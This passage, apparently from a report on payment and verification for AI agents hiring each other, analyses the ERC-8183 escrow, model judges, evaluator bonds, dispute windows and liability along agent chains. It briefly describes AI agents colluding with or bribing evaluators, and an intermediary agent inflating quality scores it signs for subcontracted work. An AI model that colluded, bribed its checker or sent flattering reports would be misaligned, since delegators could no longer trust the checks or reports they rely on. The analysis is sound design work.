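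The worker's protection has two other gaps. If the evaluator doesn't respond by the deadline, the delegator can get its money back, however good the report is. The delegator can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps. If the hook blocks approval until the deadline, the delegator can again get its money back, so a worker should inspect both the evaluator and any hook before starting.

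### Model judges as evaluators

Crapis and colleagues don't specify how an evaluator should judge quality. A smart contract can check a mathematical proof, but a person or an AI model has to judge a market report.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the unchanged escrow on a local test chain for *SoK*, their survey of agent payment systems. In one set of scripted cases, workers had to compute codes that a program could check exactly. When the evaluator's decisions did not depend on this check, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. Requiring the check stopped every wrong payment, but 8 correct submissions still went unpaid. The escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions only when workers could start the check themselves. The researchers chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't measure how often the escrow makes errors in ordinary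 use.

Sun and colleagues also had 14 models grade 120 answers to general requests, then passed the verdicts through the escrow. An answer counted as good if human raters had scored it at least 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, and 48 answers met that standard. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Evaluator | Good answers paid (of 48) | Bad answers paid (of 72) | Good share of paid answers |
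|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 57 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 31 | 28 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 19 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 23 | 16 | 59% |

If every answer had been paid for, 40% of the paid answers would have been good, so the smallest model barely helped. The stricter models approved fewer bad answers but also left more good ones unpaid. Most of the 14 models were small, and a stronger judge might do better. The escrow itself carried out every verdict correctly.

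The evaluator, GLM-5.3, gave no usable decision on 39 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its limit of 1,024 tokens. The delegator gets a refund when there is no decision, so a worker can lose its pay because the evaluator ran out of tokens.

Adding evaluators did not reliably help either. When Qwen3.5 9B and a Gemma model both had to approve, the escrow still paid for 17 bad answers. With a third model, the number fell to 13 if all three had to approve, but rose to 34 if two approvals were enough.

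### Paying the evaluator and holding it to account

The specification does not set any pay for the evaluator. The sample code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if it approves the work. With a 5% fee on the $100 report, an evaluator that approves without reading earns $5. If a careful review costs $3, an honest evaluator earns $2 when it approves and loses $3 when it rejects, so it loses money overall if fewer than 60% of the reports are good.

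Paying evaluators a fixed fee for every decision would remove the reward for approving. Later in the thread, one developer describes a fixed fee per evaluation on a test network, where evaluators don't yet have to deposit any money. The sample code also lets the contract's operator change the fees at any time, up to the full price of the job, even for jobs already under way.

A dishonest evaluator is a more serious problem. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* that a worker could bribe the evaluator, or that one party could secretly control both. ERC-8183 has no appeal or dispute process. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues advise relying on the evaluator's reputation or having the evaluator deposit a bond it can lose.

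Sun and colleagues calculate how large the bond must be. Suppose a false approval is worth g to a cheating worker, t evaluators must approve, and each loses its bond with probability q after a false approval. If the evaluators care only about money, bribing them does not pay if each bond exceeds

g / (tq).

If a fraudulent approval would gain $1,000 and the chance of losing the bond is 20%, a single evaluator needs a bond of more than $5,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. With three evaluators, each needs a bond of more than $1,667. As with random audits of model providers, the calculation depends on detecting the fraud. For a subjective task, there may be no evidence that an approval was wrong. The chance of losing the bond is then near zero, and any affordable bond is too small. The public record often doesn't help, because it can look the same whether the evaluator approved good work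 or bad.

### Current status and data on real jobs

ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026, and its sample code omits a check that its text requires. The check makes the delegator's payment fail if the price differs from what the delegator expected, which stops a worker from raising the price at the last moment.

EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that another blockchain has adopted ERC-8183. Neither the specification nor the study by Sun and colleagues gives figures for real jobs or rejections, and the escrow has no dispute stage from which disputes could be counted.

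Figures from related systems are weak evidence about holding payment until an evaluator approves the work. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports 11.64 million payments in 30 days on a single blockchain through x402, a protocol for automatic payments, but x402 does not check the work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) covers 303 jobs on a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Requesters can close jobs themselves, so the "completed" label doesn't establish that anyone did the work.

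### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

An escrow depends on someone being able to judge the work. Also in February, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework meant to ensure this before the work starts. They ran no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

Its main rule, contract-first decomposition, is to keep dividing a task until the delegator can check each part. The market report could become a list of government policies, a table of car prices, a comparison of sales forecasts and a summary. A program could confirm that every price has a date and a source, and a second agent could open the sources.

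The delegator may need to plan several ways to divide the task and get estimates of cost, time and likely success for each. Negotiating and checking all the parts also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore exempt short, low-risk tasks from this process, because it could cost more than the work is worth.

### Qualities that only the whole has

Dividing a task can lose some of what the delegator wanted. Suppose the price table and the forecasts are all accurate, but one forecast counts only battery cars and another includes plug-in hybrids. The first gives sales of 10 million this year, and the second gives 18 million in five years. A summary that reports 80% growth is wrong, even though each number passed its check.

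Another check could catch this mismatch, but only if the delegator thought of it beforehand. Other qualities, such as whether the argument is convincing or answers the client's question, depend on the work as a whole. Detailed rubrics missed such qualities in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

*DelegateEval*, published in November, keeps the division but adds a final judgement of the complete result against the original request. For a market study, programs check calculations and missing fields, while an independent reviewer decides whether the sources support the conclusions and whether the summary answers the question. The reviewer also checks that the parts agree, for example that a report and its slides use the same figures. Its necessary conditions work like FrontierCode's blocking criteria.

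*DelegateEval* lists ten kinds of task with acceptance criteria, but its dataset, scoring protocol and tests have not been developed yet, so it offers no evidence on how often delivered work is good.

The final judgement is often the hard-to-check task the delegator was trying to avoid. Dividing the work can still make that judgement easier, because the reviewer no longer has to verify every price. If no reliable judgement is possible, *DelegateEval* recommends finding a suitable expert, agreeing on a narrower task before work starts, or leaving acceptance pending. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, usually need repeated human feedback.

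### Four kinds of verification

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish four ways to check a part once it is small enough. An ERC-8183 evaluator could use any of them.

| Kind | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The delegator checks the result, for example by running tests | The delegator needs the skill, tools and access |
| Trusted third party | An auditor, an expert or a panel checks it | The delegator has to trust the third party |
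| Cryptographic proof | The worker proves that an agreed program produced the result, without revealing private data | The program may not do what the delegator wanted |
| Consensus game | Several agents judge the result, and those in the majority share a reward | The agents may share a mistake |

For the price table, a cryptographic proof could show that an agreed program calculated the averages correctly, but not that the prices were right. A consensus game could check both, but adding agents helps only up to a point. Sun and colleagues show that if each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, a majority vote can still be wrong 7% of the time, no matter how many agents vote.

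### Signed reports along a chain

If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A often has no contract with C and cannot watch it work. B may also want to keep C's identity secret. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make B responsible for checking C's work.

B writes a short report on C's work, such as "Sub-task_2 completed, quality score: 0.87", signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. When B delivers the final work, it includes all the signed reports from further down the chain. A then checks B's own contribution and whether B properly checked C's.

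The signature proves that B made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that 0.87 is the right score. B has a reason to be generous, because A might reject the whole job if part of it looks weak. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's methods of checking. This gives A some assurance, but B could still apply those methods carelessly to a particular job.

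### Bonds and the dispute window

ERC-8183 refunds the delegator if nobody decides whether to approve the work, whereas the framework favours the worker by default. The worker deposits a bond before starting, and the contract treats the work as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and deposits a matching bond. If an automatic check cannot settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

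This saves effort when most work is good, because nobody needs to rule on undisputed results. But it protects only delegators that examine the work in time, and a dishonest delegator could challenge good work in the hope that the panel makes a mistake. Suppose the price is P, each bond is D, and the panel is right with probability r. Ignoring other costs, a false challenge does not pay if

D > P(1 − r)/r.

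In a sample bid from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent offers to work for $5 with a bond of $0.50. If the delegator's bond is also $0.50, the panel would have to be right more than 91% of the time to deter false challenges. At 82% accuracy, the estimate for a single GDPval expert, the delegator's bond would have to exceed $1.10.

An honest delegator may not bother to challenge bad work at this price either. An expert's review in GDPval cost $86, and Tomašev and colleagues don't specify who pays the panel. The dispute process is useful for such small jobs only if the panel is very cheap.

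### A faulty result at the end of a three-agent chain

Suppose agent A buys the market report from B for $100, and B pays C $40 for the price table. B deposits a $25 bond with A's contract, and C deposits a $10 bond with B's. C's table lists prices for the wrong car models.

B should check the table first. If B's check passes 30% of faulty tables and A relies on B's signature, A accepts 30% of them. If A repeats the check with equal accuracy, only 9% pass both checks, provided their mistakes are independent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, about 17% pass both. To reduce the cost, A can repeat the check on only a random sample of tables.

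The outcome depends on when someone discovers the fault. The table assumes that the panel always rules correctly and leaves out computing costs.

| When someone finds the fault | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B finds it during its dispute window with C | Gets a correct report for $100 | Gets $40 back, hires a replacement and earns $60 | Loses its $10 bond |
| A finds it while both windows are open | Gets $100 back | Recovers $40 from C but loses its $25 bond | Loses its $10 bond |
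| A finds it after C's window has closed | Gets $100 back | Loses $65 | Keeps $40 |
| A finds it after both windows have closed | Has paid $100 and bears any further loss | Keeps $60 | Keeps $40 |

The situation in the third row can easily happen by accident. If C delivers on day 3, B delivers on day 7 and both challenge windows last seven days, C's window closes on day 10 and B's on day 14. If A challenges on day 12, B has to refund A but can no longer challenge C. B can avoid this by keeping C's window open for more than 11 days, but then C has to wait longer for its money. In a longer chain, the agents at the far end would wait longest.

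Suppose the fault appears on day 60, after A's owner has lost $5,000 by ordering cars at the wrong prices. By then, both escrows are empty and both bonds have been returned. Tomašev and colleagues hold B liable to A under their contract, and C liable to B under theirs, but the only automatic consequence they describe at this stage is a lower reputation score. To recover the $5,000, A's owner would need a contract that covers late faults and would have to find a person or company behind B that can pay. ERC-8183 has no dispute window, so A's owner would be in this position as soon as the evaluator approves the work.

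Reputation alone is a weak penalty because an agent's owner could sell its identity or register a new one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that ERC-8004, the identity and reputation system that Crapis and colleagues recommend, represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer. The reviews may also provide little information about finished work. Sun and colleagues examined 219 ERC-8004 feedback documents and found no job identifier in any of the fields they searched.

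For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. If B accepts liability, it owes A's owner the $5,000 even if it recovers nothing from C. If one job in 200 led to such a loss, B would have to charge an extra $25 per report to cover it. A's owner would also need some assurance, such as an insurance policy, that B could pay 50 times the price of the job.
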